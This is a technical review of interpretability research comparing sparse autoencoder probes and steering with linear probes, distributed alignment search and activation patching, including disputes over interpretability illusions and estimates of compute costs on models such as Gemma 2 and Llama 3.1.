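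Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether a tweet expresses happiness. They used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 autoencoder latents whose average values differed most between the two classes, then trained a logistic classifier on those latents. They compared these classifiers with five kinds trained directly on the activations, including logistic regression and small neural networks.

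With many methods and many tasks, some SAE probe will score best on some task by luck. The experiment therefore simulates a practitioner who, for each task, picks the method with the best validation score before seeing any test results. It measures whether adding SAE probes to the available methods raises the practitioner's average test score.

- **Plenty of balanced data:** she picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and her average score fell slightly.
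- **Scarce data:** with anything from 2 to 1,024 training examples, SAE probes gave no average improvement.
- **Class imbalance:** the same was true when positive examples made up anything from 5% to 95% of the data.
- **Label noise:** the researchers flipped up to half of the training labels at random. Validation labels were wrong too, so they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and it had no advantage.
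- **Distribution shift:** on eight tasks with altered test data, such as translated text or changed names, logistic regression generalised better overall.

One task from the last group was to detect the phrase "living room". The dictionary had a latent for this phrase with an AUROC of 0.99 on English text, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 on French translations because it was not active on the French phrase. The researchers also had a language model discard latents that looked irrelevant to the task. On two tasks, this raised the AUROC on altered data by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the change of data had lowered it, so the main weakness was in the relevant latents.

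SAE probes did look useful in one test of label noise on CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. A latent that seemed to respond to ungrammatical text often disagreed with the labels, and the labels often looked wrong. A vote among three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000. On those disputed sentences, the single latent matched the vote most often, followed by a probe with 128 latents, and logistic regression did much worse than both. Nobody had trained the latent on CoLA, so it could not have learned the labellers' mistakes. But logistic regression had also picked out mislabelled sentences, so a researcher could have discovered the problem without an SAE.

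### How a weak baseline can favour SAEs

An earlier study by researchers at Anthropic found that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones. For the SAE probe, the study took each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, which helps when the evidence is spread over many tokens. For the ordinary probe, it took the highest value of each raw coordinate of the activation, which is a poor summary because single coordinates of the residual stream may not mean anything.

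Kantamneni and colleagues showed how much the result depends on the baseline. When every probe read only the last token, SAE probes beat the baseline on 2.2% of tasks. When only the SAE probes could use the whole prompt, they won on 19.6%. That fell to 8.7% when the researchers gave the baseline a learned way of weighting tokens, similar to an attention head.

*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the study, describes the results as "substantially more negative" than those the researchers posted a few months earlier. It also warns that better reconstruction may not mean better results on useful tasks. Among eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024, newer ones gave slightly better probing results, but the trend was not statistically significant.

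Goodfire, a company that works on SAEs, objects that recent evaluations mostly use clean labels and little distribution shift, which may underestimate SAE probes. The objection only partly applies to Kantamneni and colleagues, who tested both noisy labels and distribution shift. But they flipped labels at random, whereas human labellers tend to repeat the same kinds of mistake, as CoLA suggests. They also tested distribution shift on only eight tasks, a small sample of the ways data can change. They acknowledge that even a perfect dictionary might give only a modest advantage, so these results are better evidence about whether to use SAEs for classification than about whether the latents are real.

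### Detecting harmful intent

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how well SAE probes recognise when a user wants help with something harmful. They expected these probes to do well on unfamiliar data, because a probe restricted to a few meaningful latents should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

Probes were trained at layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B on 4,046 harmful and harmless prompts. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, text meant to get round a model's refusals. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. The 3,850 unfamiliar test prompts came from other datasets, with different jailbreaks and other kinds of harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as requests for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous question.

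An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on unfamiliar data. The best single SAE latent could not even fit the training set. Probes with about 20 latents fitted it and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. The researchers had predicted the opposite. Because the SAE had learned from general text, they trained it further on chat data, but that closed only about half the gap.

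Part of the reason is that the SAE discards relevant information. The researchers trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations. Its AUROC was only 0.0018 lower on familiar test prompts, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. On the unfamiliar prompts, this raised the share of pairs in which the probe ranked a harmless prompt above a harmful one from roughly 0.1% to about 5%. Testing the reconstructions only on familiar prompts would have missed nearly all of this loss.

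The SAE may also be unable to express harmful intent compactly. Smith and colleagues point out that the concept depends on the judgement of whoever labels the data and may not be a simple combination of the model's own concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would fail. In retrospect, they were unsure whether even an ideal dictionary should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data.

The linear probe did benefit from the SAE work. By inspecting SAE latents, the team found that only the harmless prompts contained questions, and it removed such cues before the final comparison. Otherwise, the probe might have relied on question marks and generalised less well. The team still reduced its work on SAEs because of this result, AxBench, the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, and similar studies. It argued that no single failure is decisive, but that successes should be easier to find if SAEs were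 a major advance in interpretability.

### Choosing latents by their effect on the output

The case for SAEs is stronger on steering, because AxBench may have chosen the wrong latents. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish latents that respond to something in the input from latents that change what the model writes. They multiply a latent's decoder direction by the model's final matrix to find the 20 tokens it promotes most. The latent is an input feature if it is active on those tokens, and an output feature if it makes the model produce them.

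To measure the effect on output, the researchers run the model on the neutral words "In my experience," with the latent turned up strongly. They find the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens and compute

P = (1 − r/|V|) · p,

where r is the token's rank, p is its probability and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is P with the latent turned up minus P without it. It takes one extra run per latent and no labelled data.

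One latent in Gemma 2 2B, active on words like "primary", had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Turning it up moderately had no visible effect, and turning it up further made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". A latent for "hair" had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and at the right strength it made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl's hair. Latents rarely score high on both. Those with high input scores are concentrated in the early layers and those with high output scores in the later ones, so someone who picks latents by reading the texts that activate them may well pick ones that cannot steer the model.

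Arad and colleagues report that dropping latents with output scores below 0.1 makes SAE steering competitive with supervised methods on AxBench's concepts for Gemma 2 9B. They report a two- to threefold improvement in steering, but much of it comes from a change in the test.

| SAE steering on Gemma 2 9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| AxBench's published score | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Arad and colleagues, all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
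| Arad and colleagues, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The scores in the middle row are well above AxBench's even without a filter. Arad and colleagues used a different judge, different instructions and a different order of averaging. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of each answer's three ratings, then averages over the answers. Arad and colleagues first averaged each rating over a concept's answers, then took the harmonic mean. Suppose one answer scores 2 for the concept, 0 for the instruction and 2 for fluency, and another scores 0, 2 and 2. AxBench gives both answers 0, so the average is 0. Averaging first gives 1, 1 and 2, which have a harmonic mean of 1.2. Averaging first can never lower a score, and it gives a positive score to a latent that ignores half the instructions and has no effect on the other half.

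The filter improved the SAEs' steering scores by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31, compared with their unfiltered scores. Even these gains are generous, because the filter removes concepts along with latents, while the supervised methods' published scores cover all 500 concepts. The output score clearly helps predict which latents will steer. Showing that SAEs match supervised methods would require scoring both on the concepts that remain after filtering, with the same judge and the same averaging.

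### Choosing latents with human labels

Jørgensen and Hansen offer the most direct reply to AxBench. They replaced the automatic descriptions with tags that users of the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange had given their own posts, such as "baseball". For each latent they measured the proportion of a post's tokens on which it was active, and predicted a tag whenever that proportion passed a threshold. They then scored every pairing of a latent with a tag by a version of the F1 score,

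F1 = 2TP / (2TP + c·FP + FN),

where TP, FP and FN count true positives, false positives and false negatives. The weight c adjusts for how common a tag is. With their settings, a false positive counts about ten times as much as a false negative for a tag on 1% of posts, so a latent scores well only if it is rarely active on other posts.

One team dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with output scores below 0.001, then kept the 50 best tag-latent pairs. They steered Gemma 2 9B by fixing each latent at a high value. On several of the 11 forums they tried, SAE steering scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline (around 0.6), but still below prompting. They had tuned the procedure only on layer 32, and it also worked on layer 17.

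Jørgensen and Hansen say their method differs from AxBench in tuning the steering strength separately for each latent, but Wu and colleagues also chose the strength separately for every concept. Jørgensen and Hansen used more instructions to choose it, 15 at a time compared with AxBench's five, but their control suggests that the procedure matters little. When they applied it to 100 random latents with the Neuronpedia descriptions, the scores were largely consistent with AxBench's. The improvement must therefore come mainly from which latents and concepts they tested.

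The comparison with LoRA is hard to interpret because the SAE and LoRA were tested on different concepts. AxBench chose concepts at random from Neuronpedia's catalogue of latents, many with vague or wrong descriptions. Jørgensen and Hansen kept the 50 cleanest matches between 131,000 latents and common Stack Exchange tags, so they tested only concepts that the SAE was known to represent well. They did not train LoRA on those concepts but took its score from AxBench, where it had to learn from the harder descriptions. Prompting scored higher on the tags than on the Neuronpedia descriptions, which suggests that the tags are easier, and LoRA would probably have scored higher on them too.

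Easier concepts do not fully explain why SAE steering improved with the tags. On the concept rating alone, it nearly caught up with prompting, whereas with the Neuronpedia descriptions it lagged well behind. If the tags were merely simpler, SAE steering and prompting should have gained about equally. Jørgensen and Hansen also compared their chosen latents with random ones, keeping the Neuronpedia descriptions for both, and the chosen latents steered better even without the filter on output scores. So the matching procedure does find latents that affect the output, although it selects them only by when they are active. These results suggest that an SAE can steer well towards the concepts it represents cleanly. Nobody has yet shown that it steers as well as LoRA towards a concept that the user picks without first checking the SAE.

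The claim is limited by the same method's failure to steer Llama 3.1 8B well with the public SAEs for that model. Every score on this benchmark is also noisy, because the judge sometimes gave a concept rating of 0 to answers that plainly included the concept, such as a programming comment written in Spanish when the concept was Spain. The researchers call steering with latents a form of "controlled damage" and expect it to be more useful for checking what a latent does than for products.

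### Do more interpretable SAEs steer better?

More interpretable SAEs tend to steer somewhat better. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity, and ranked them by interpretability and by AxBench's steering score. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.298, which means that the more interpretable of two SAEs also steered better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest for the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and disappeared for those with hundreds of active latents.

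They then selected latents by how much each one changes the model's confidence in its next token. Confidence here is

C = −(1/k) Σ log p_j,

summed over the k most likely tokens, and the selection favours latents that change C most in either direction. On Gemma 2 2B the average steering score rose from 0.133 to 0.328, compared with 0.233 when they selected by output score. On Gemma 2 9B the figures were 0.142, 0.289 and 0.255. Across the three models these averages work out at about 30% better than the output score, not the 52.5% that the abstract reports. Some of the gain may also be an artefact, because the researchers tried several groups of latents for each SAE and kept the group that steered best.

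Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.069 between an SAE's interpretability and the percentage improvement in steering from selecting its best latents. They conclude that interpretability no longer predicts steering among the best latents, but this does not quite follow, because an SAE that already steered well has less room for a large percentage gain. A more basic limit is that they compared whole SAEs, so their results do not show whether, within one SAE, a latent with a clear meaning steers better than a latent without one.

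### Why activations cannot settle the question

These studies repeatedly find that the texts that activate a latent are a poor guide to the effect of changing it. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves that this is a limit of the evidence, so a better score of the same kind would not remove it.

In the earlier example with the activation (s, t), the logit difference is 5t, but s and t are always equal on real prompts, so 5s fits every observation equally well. A researcher therefore cannot distinguish the two formulas using correlations, probe weights or differences in averages, however many prompts she collects. The formulas give different results only when she changes s or t so that they are no longer equal. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that if an intervention moves the activation in a direction in which real activations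 do not vary, observations alone cannot determine the size or sign of its effect.

The model's gradient supplies what is missing. For an intervention that adds Δ to the activation, they define its attribution as

α = E[Δ · ∇F],

where F is the output of interest and E averages over prompts. This is the estimate that attribution patching uses. In the example the gradient is (0, 5), so adding 1 to s has an attribution of 0 and adding 1 to t has an attribution of 5. A linear probe on s predicts a change of 5 for adding 1 to s, because on real prompts the output rises by 5 whenever s rises by 1. The whole error comes from t, which always moves with s in the data but stays still under the intervention. Guo and colleagues show that a probe's error can have two other sources. The output may respond in a curve, so that the average slope across prompts differs from the local slope. The size of the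 edit may also vary with the model's sensitivity, as it can when a researcher sets a rarely active latent to zero.

The comparison covered four pairs of models and SAEs, using GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. The changes that probes predicted were typically tens to hundreds of times larger than the attributions. In tests that set single latents to zero, the gradient predicted the direction of the effect in 91% to 97% of cases, and the probes did so in 17% to 35%. Probes can score below the 50% expected from guessing because a probe that reads only the last token predicts no change for a latent that is inactive there, and a prediction of zero cannot have the right sign.

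In one example chosen after the fact, Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Zeroing the latent that a statistical method ranked first hardly changed this probability. Zeroing the latent that the method ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although this edit was a quarter the size of the first. The gradient approximately predicted both results.

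Guo and colleagues measure the probability of a known answer, so a large attribution does not guarantee that a steered response will be fluent and still follow the instruction. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also finds that choosing the latents with the highest statistical scores is not the best way to steer. It reports that latents pointing in a similar direction to a probe steer about as well as the top-scoring ones, possibly because the SAE has split one concept among several latents. For anyone who still wants to steer with an SAE, a practical approach is to use activations to list candidate latents, then choose among them by their effects on the output.

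## Which method isolates a variable the model computes with?

Steering succeeds if the output moves in the right direction. A harder test is to change one variable inside the model, leave the others alone, and predict the exact output. Suppose a researcher wants to change only the continent that a model associates with Paris. After her patch, the model should complete "Paris is on the continent of" with "Asia", but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". Swapping in the whole activation from a prompt about Tokyo would change both completions.

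Directions trained to isolate a variable do better on this test than neurons or SAE latents. Researchers still dispute how much passing the test proves, because a trained direction can sometimes create the effect they were looking for.

### Distributed alignment search

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the directions to patch. The researcher first writes an algorithm that the model might follow, as she would to measure interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). She then chooses one of the algorithm's variables, a place in the model and the number of directions to learn, k.

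1. She runs the model on the original and counterfactual prompts and saves the activations h and h_c.
2. She multiplies both by an orthogonal matrix R, which rotates them into new coordinates.
3. She replaces the first k rotated coordinates of h with those of h_c.
4. She rotates the result back and lets the model finish its run.
5. She compares the output with what the algorithm gives after the same change, and adjusts R by gradient descent to reduce the cross-entropy loss.

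Training changes only R. If the columns of V are the k learned directions, the patched activation is

h′ = h + VVᵀ(h_c − h),

so everything at right angles to those directions keeps its original value. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, a 2025 paper, describes this as activation patching in a transformed basis. A probe learns from labels and may find a direction that later layers ignore. DAS learns from the model's output after the patch, so a direction with no effect gets a high loss.

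Geiger and colleagues illustrate the rotation with a network that computes "p and q", where each input is 0 or 1. Its two neurons are h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q, and it outputs "true" if they sum to more than 1.8. Suppose the original input is p = 0, q = 1 and the counterfactual is p = 1, q = 1. Changing p alone should make the output true. Replacing only h₁ with its counterfactual value gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the output stays false, because each neuron mixes the two inputs. Rotating the activation by 20° separates p from q. Replacing the first rotated coordinate with its counterfactual value and rotating back gives 0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88, so the output becomes true.

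They then trained a small network to decide whether two pairs of objects are both equal or both unequal, as opposed to one of each. In its first layer, DAS found directions for whether the objects in each pair are equal, with an IIA of 1.00. The best groups of neurons found by brute-force search scored 0.60, and guessing would score about 0.5. These results are the best of three runs, scored on the training data.

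A second experiment shows why even a perfect score needs a further check. The researchers fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another when the two differ by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a subspace for whether the first word implies the second, again with an IIA of 1.00. But a second rotation within that subspace isolated the identity of the first word almost perfectly (0.98). The subspace therefore seemed to hold the identities of the two words, from which later layers could work out the relation. The same check scored 0.51 in the equality network, so that network seems to encode equality itself.

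With DAS, the researcher has to choose k, the size of the subspace. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns that size along with the rotation.

### Masking features that already exist

A researcher can also keep a fixed set of features and learn only which ones to swap. Each feature gets a number m between 0 and 1, and the patched value is

(1 − m) · original value + m · counterfactual value.

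Training uses the same target outputs as DAS and gradually pushes each m towards 0 or 1. In MIB, Mueller and colleagues apply masks to three kinds of feature: single coordinates of the activation, which they call neurons; principal components, which are orthogonal directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them; and SAE latents. When they patch SAE latents, they add back the original activation's reconstruction error. This avoids damaging the model, but the patch doesn't change any information about the variable that is in the error.

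### MIB's test of variables

Each prompt in MIB's multiple-choice task gives a fact, such as that a box is brown, followed by a question about it, such as what colour the box is. The proposed algorithm finds the position of the right option, then looks up its letter. Suppose the right option is fourth in the original prompt, with the letter D, and second in the counterfactual prompt, with the letter R. Patching in the counterfactual position should make the model answer B, the second letter in the original prompt. Patching in the counterfactual answer letter should make it answer R. A method that mixes up the two variables will fail one of these tests.

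MIB takes its task about cities from RAVEL (Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models), an earlier benchmark, and uses the questions about a city's country, continent and language. Half of the original prompts ask about the patched attribute, so the answer should change to the counterfactual city's. The other half ask about a different attribute, so the answer should stay the same. A patch that does nothing would be right on about half the pairs, so 50% is a better reference point than zero. Some counterfactual prompts ask about another attribute, and others are sentences from Wikipedia that mention the city.

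The table gives IIA in percent. The first number is the mean over layers and kinds of counterfactual, and the number in brackets is for the best layer. The first three columns are for Gemma 2 2B.

| Method | Answer position | Answer letter | Continent | Carry, Gemma 2 2B | Carry, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (93) | 95 (97) | 75 (85) | 31 (35) | 54 (65) |
| Masked neurons | 63 (84) | 84 (99) | 66 (71) | 33 (43) | 47 (58) |
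| Masked principal components | 52 (81) | 57 (96) | 63 (70) | 32 (44) | 37 (56) |
| Masked SAE latents | 51 (65) | 73 (90) | 64 (72) | 32 (44) | 38 (55) |
| Whole vector | 44 (77) | 61 (100) | 48 (62) | 29 (35) | 35 (45) |

DAS has the highest mean on every variable except the carry in Gemma. The means are useful for comparing methods, but even a perfect method might average below 100 because the model may not have computed the variable yet in the early layers. The best-layer scores can overstate how well a method isolates a variable. For example, swapping the whole vector scores 100 on the answer letter because the final token's activation at the end of the last layer determines the next word. The multiple-choice test set has only 50 questions, so differences of a few points there mean little.

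SAE latents are no better than neurons at isolating the continent and clearly worse at isolating the answer position, which fits AxBench's findings on detection and steering. At their best layer they score 65 on position, below the whole vector's 77. A mask that selected every latent would swap everything except the reconstruction error, so either that error contains much of the position information or the training found a poor mask. Principal components had lower means than masked SAE latents in all six comparisons on the city task, so Mueller and colleagues are too harsh in describing masked SAE latents as the worst method apart from the whole vector.

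DAS has an advantage because it learns a rotation with supervision, while the masks can only choose among existing features. DAS can also represent any set of k neurons or k principal components. Mueller and colleagues call its score a "skyline" for judging unsupervised features, but it isn't a strict upper limit, because a mask may select more than k features and DAS may not find the best rotation.

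### Why the carry is hard to find

In two-digit addition, no method does much better than chance on Gemma. Llama's scores look more promising, but they depend heavily on the kind of counterfactual. One kind changes the carry but keeps the tens digits of both numbers, as when the original is 17 + 75 = 92 and the counterfactual is 11 + 71 = 82. Setting the carry to 0 in the original should give 82, which is also the counterfactual's answer, so a patch that copies the tens digit of that answer passes just as well as one that changes the carry.

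Random counterfactuals separate the two explanations. In the earlier example, which patches activations from 30 + 47 into 17 + 25, changing the carry would give 32, while copying the tens digit would give 72. On these pairs, Mueller and colleagues report "a total failure" for Llama. Their DAS directions had probably encoded the tens digit of the answer. The models may have no carry variable, or may represent it in a way no linear subspace captures.

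One team in the BlackboxNLP 2025 competition partly tested the second possibility by adding non-linear functions to DAS. On Llama, its simpler version, with no extra MLP, raised the mean score from 75 to 84 for continent, from 58 to 70 for country, and from 63 to 72 for language. On multiple choice, the gains over DAS were at most four points. On the carry, this version scored 53, against 54 for ordinary DAS.

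The warning from Arad and colleagues about non-linear maps may matter less here, because they report that the larger version uses its MLP only during training. If testing uses a plain rotation, the gain may come from finding a better rotation.

### The subspace illusion

Even a linear patch can pass the test without finding what the model uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that takes a number x, computes h = (x, 0, x), and outputs

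y = 2h₂ + h₃ = x.

The first entry varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second would affect the output if it were nonzero, but it is dormant (0 on every input). Only the third carries x to the output.

Suppose x is 1 in the original run and 5 in the counterfactual run. Patching h₃ makes the output 5, as expected. But so does patching along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which leaves h₃ alone:

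1. The two activations differ by (4, 0, 4).
2. The component of this difference along v is 4/√2, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0) to the original activation, (1, 0, 1).
3. The patched activation is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The patch uses the variation in h₁ to switch on h₂, which is never active in an ordinary run.

The same thing can happen in an MLP layer. GPT-2 small's MLPs have 3,072 neurons but write to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activation space cannot affect the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS on the indirect-object task to find a direction that encodes which name comes first, both in the layer 8 MLP, which contributes little to the known circuit, and in the residual stream just after it. They then removed the part of each direction that should have no effect, which for the residual stream was the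 part that the name mover heads cannot read.

| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the inactive part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the inactive part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

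A fall of 100% makes the two names equally likely, and a larger fall makes the model prefer the wrong one. The MLP direction gets most of its effect from a part that cannot affect the output by itself, and patching the whole MLP does not reproduce the effect. The residual-stream direction passes both checks. Makelov and colleagues expect fewer illusions there because everything earlier layers computed at that position passes through the residual stream. Most of MIB's results come from the residual stream, so by that reasoning they are less likely to be illusions.

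### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that the check would also reject the correct direction in the three-number example, (0, 0, 1). Removing its inactive part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with that vector moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of to 5.

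This calculation depends on the vector's length. Makelov and colleagues patch along the line that a vector spans, which means rescaling the vector to length one. The output is then 5 again. Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger, but in this network rescaling removes it. Their broader complaint still holds, because the illusory direction also gives 5 after rescaling. A network with one output has only one direction that affects that output, so the check cannot distinguish good directions from bad ones. GPT-2's MLP has up to 768 such directions, so the check can be informative there.

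Wu and colleagues also argue that these patches reveal real structure. A network can compute x as x − x + x, with two copies that normally cancel, and a patch may disturb only one of them. Makelov and colleagues accept this as an equivalent description but find it implausible that so many MLPs contain such pairs. They found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices. This is their best evidence, because random weights cannot contain a copy that the model learned to use.

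The two groups also disagree about whether the GPT-2 result is large enough to matter. Wu and colleagues consider flipping 4.2% of answers a failure to find anything, and point out that when the model is almost undecided, the logit difference can halve without changing the answer. But GPT-2 is rarely undecided on this task. Its average logit difference of about 3.5 corresponds to odds of 33 to 1 for the right name, and a 46.7% fall in that difference reduces the odds to about 6 to 1. That is a real effect for one component, although it would seldom pass a test based on IIA.

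Their criticism of a second experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues also found illusory directions that made GPT-2 XL place landmarks such as the Eiffel Tower in another city, but they trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts. Such a direction may represent only "give the counterfactual answer". DAS needs many training examples and separate test examples. This objection doesn't apply to the indirect-object experiment, which tested on new names and sentence templates.

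Both groups agree that DAS finds the position signal in the residual stream. Wu and colleagues measured an IIA of about 11% before layer 8, 48% in the output of that layer's attention block, and 69% after the layer. No single head in the layer scored above zero, so the signal appears to be spread across several heads.

### Can a flexible map find any algorithm?

DAS uses a rotation because it assumes that a model represents variables in linear subspaces. Nothing in the general definition of the test requires this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without this restriction, some map will align any algorithm for a task with any network that solves it, under four further assumptions:

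- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs give different activations at every layer.
- Some activation at each layer can produce each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to match the order of the algorithm's steps.

The main idea of the proof comes from the second and third assumptions. If every prompt has its own activation, a flexible enough map can itself identify the prompt, compute the variable, and put the result in chosen coordinates. After the swap, the reverse map can select an activation that makes the network give the required answer.

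The proof shows only that such a map exists. Sutter and colleagues call it "a form of extreme overfitting", with no guarantee that anyone could learn the map from limited data or that it would work on new prompts. So they trained reversible neural networks as maps and tested them on held-out examples. For the indirect-object task, the variable was whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. The maps reached an IIA of 100% on Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task.

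Simpler maps gave more informative results. In Pythia 410M, rotations came close to a perfect score only after full training, and their scores rose roughly as the model got better at the task. An eight-layer non-linear map scored almost perfectly throughout training, so its score did not reflect what the model had learned. In the equality network, however, no map, including the flexible ones, did better than chance for an algorithm that stores the first object. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the maps' limited size.

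Restricting the map to a rotation does not remove the problem. Geiger and colleagues had already found that DAS scores above chance on random networks when the hidden layer is far larger than the input. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows, in theory and in experiments, that linear maps can link causally unrelated features so that together they imitate the proposed variable. More flexible maps increase the risk. In one of the paper's tests, such a map could make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural.

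A false alignment does not show that the proposed variable is absent, since the model may represent it non-linearly somewhere else. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that a model and an algorithm can agree under every matching intervention without this showing where the model represents each variable. To claim a location, the researcher must also assign each variable a separate part of the model.

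Sutter and colleagues compare the problem to the old dispute over how powerful a probe should be, and note that researchers have already adapted control tasks to this kind of test. *Parasite Features* still recommends more flexible maps when simple ones fail, provided the tasks are demanding. The carry is a good variable to try this on, because rotations have failed to isolate it and random counterfactuals expose the obvious shortcut. A flexible map that passed that test would be much better evidence if the same kind of map, trained the same way, failed on a copy of the model with random weights.

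## What does each method cost, and how does the cost grow with the model?

Repeating an experiment on a copy of the model with random weights, as a control, roughly doubles the compute needed, so compute limits how much checking researchers can do. They use some compute once, to train something reusable such as an SAE, and some for each new question, such as which heads produce "Paris". A company that monitors live traffic also uses compute for every token its model processes.

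This section uses Gemma 2 2B as its example because researchers have applied all three methods to it. It has about 2.6 billion parameters, 26 layers and a residual stream of 2,304 dimensions. For each token, a forward pass takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter, or 5.2 billion in total, and a backward pass takes about twice as many. The estimates below assume a GPU that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. At that speed, Gemma processes a 20-token prompt in about a millisecond. Real jobs often take at least twice as long, so the ratios between methods are more reliable than the totals.

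### Training a probe or a dictionary

A linear probe on Gemma has 2,305 parameters, one weight for each dimension plus the threshold. Computing the activations for a few hundred short examples takes a few seconds at most, and fitting the probe is just as quick.

An SAE with 32 latents for each of Gemma's 2,304 dimensions has 73,728 latents. Its encoder and decoder each contain 2,304 × 73,728 weights, or about 170 million, for a total of about 340 million. Each SAE works at only one place in the model, and having one for each of the 26 layers takes 8.8 billion parameters, more than three times as many as Gemma itself has.

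Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs of this size on 500 million tokens, which took about 12 hours each on one A100 GPU. At $2 an hour, one SAE costs $24, and a set for all 26 layers takes 312 hours and costs $624. A university group could easily afford that, but researchers usually train more than one SAE per layer. Korznikov and colleagues, for example, trained each design at five levels of sparsity.

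Google's researchers used far more data for Gemma Scope, their public collection of SAEs. For Gemma 2 2B, they used 4 billion tokens for dictionaries of 16,000 latents, 8 billion for 32,000 to 524,000 latents, and 16 billion for a million, according to *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026). Training the 73,728-latent SAE on 8 billion tokens would take 16 times as long, or 192 hours, and cost $384. Training one for each of the 26 layers would take about 5,000 hours and cost about $10,000. The extra data may well be worth the money, because Ghosh and colleagues found that latents keep changing long after the usual scores level off.

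A probe's size is proportional to the model's width, d. A probe on Llama 3 8B, which has a width of 4,096, has 4,097 parameters. An SAE grows faster, with about 2kd² parameters for k latents per dimension. A transformer layer's size is also roughly proportional to d², so a full set of SAEs, one per layer, remains a fairly constant multiple of the model's size. With k = 32, the multiple is 3.4 for Gemma 2 2B and 4.3 for Llama 3 8B, whose set would have 34 billion parameters. If the number of training tokens stays fixed, the compute needed to train a full set grows roughly in proportion to the model's size.

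### Patching every edge

Exact patching takes more compute when the researcher divides the model more finely. Gemma has 208 attention heads, so patching each one on 1,000 prompt pairs takes 208,000 forward passes, or less than four minutes at the assumed speed. Patching the residual stream at every layer and every position of a 20-token prompt takes about nine minutes.

Edges are far more numerous. In the usual way of counting, each head has separate inputs for its queries, keys and values, while each MLP and the final output have one input each. Every input receives an edge from the token embedding and from every earlier head and MLP. A model with L layers of H heads therefore has

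E = Σ {3H[1 + l(H + 1)] + (l + 1)(H + 1)} + 1 + L(H + 1)

edges, where the sum runs over layers l = 0 to L − 1. The largest term grows with the square of the number of layers and the square of the number of heads. The table applies this formula to the four models in MIB's circuit comparison and estimates the computing time for 1,000 pairs of 20-token prompts. Where heads share keys and values, it counts them as if each head had its own.

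| Model | Layers × heads | Edges | Exact patching | Attribution patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 × 12 | 32,491 | 27 minutes | 0.2 seconds |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 24 × 14 | 179,749 | 10 hours | 0.8 seconds |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 × 8 | 74,218 | 21 hours | 4 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 × 32 | 1,592,881 | 59 days | 13 seconds |

Exact edge patching needs one forward pass per edge for every pair, while attribution patching needs the equivalent of four forward passes per pair. On Gemma, exact patching takes about 18,600 times as much compute as attribution patching. Llama has three times as many parameters as Gemma, and attribution patching takes three times as much compute on it. Exact patching takes 66 times as much, because each pass needs more compute and there are 21 times as many edges. Parameter count alone is a poor guide to the compute exact patching needs, since Qwen is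 the second-smallest model in the table but has more than twice as many edges as Gemma.

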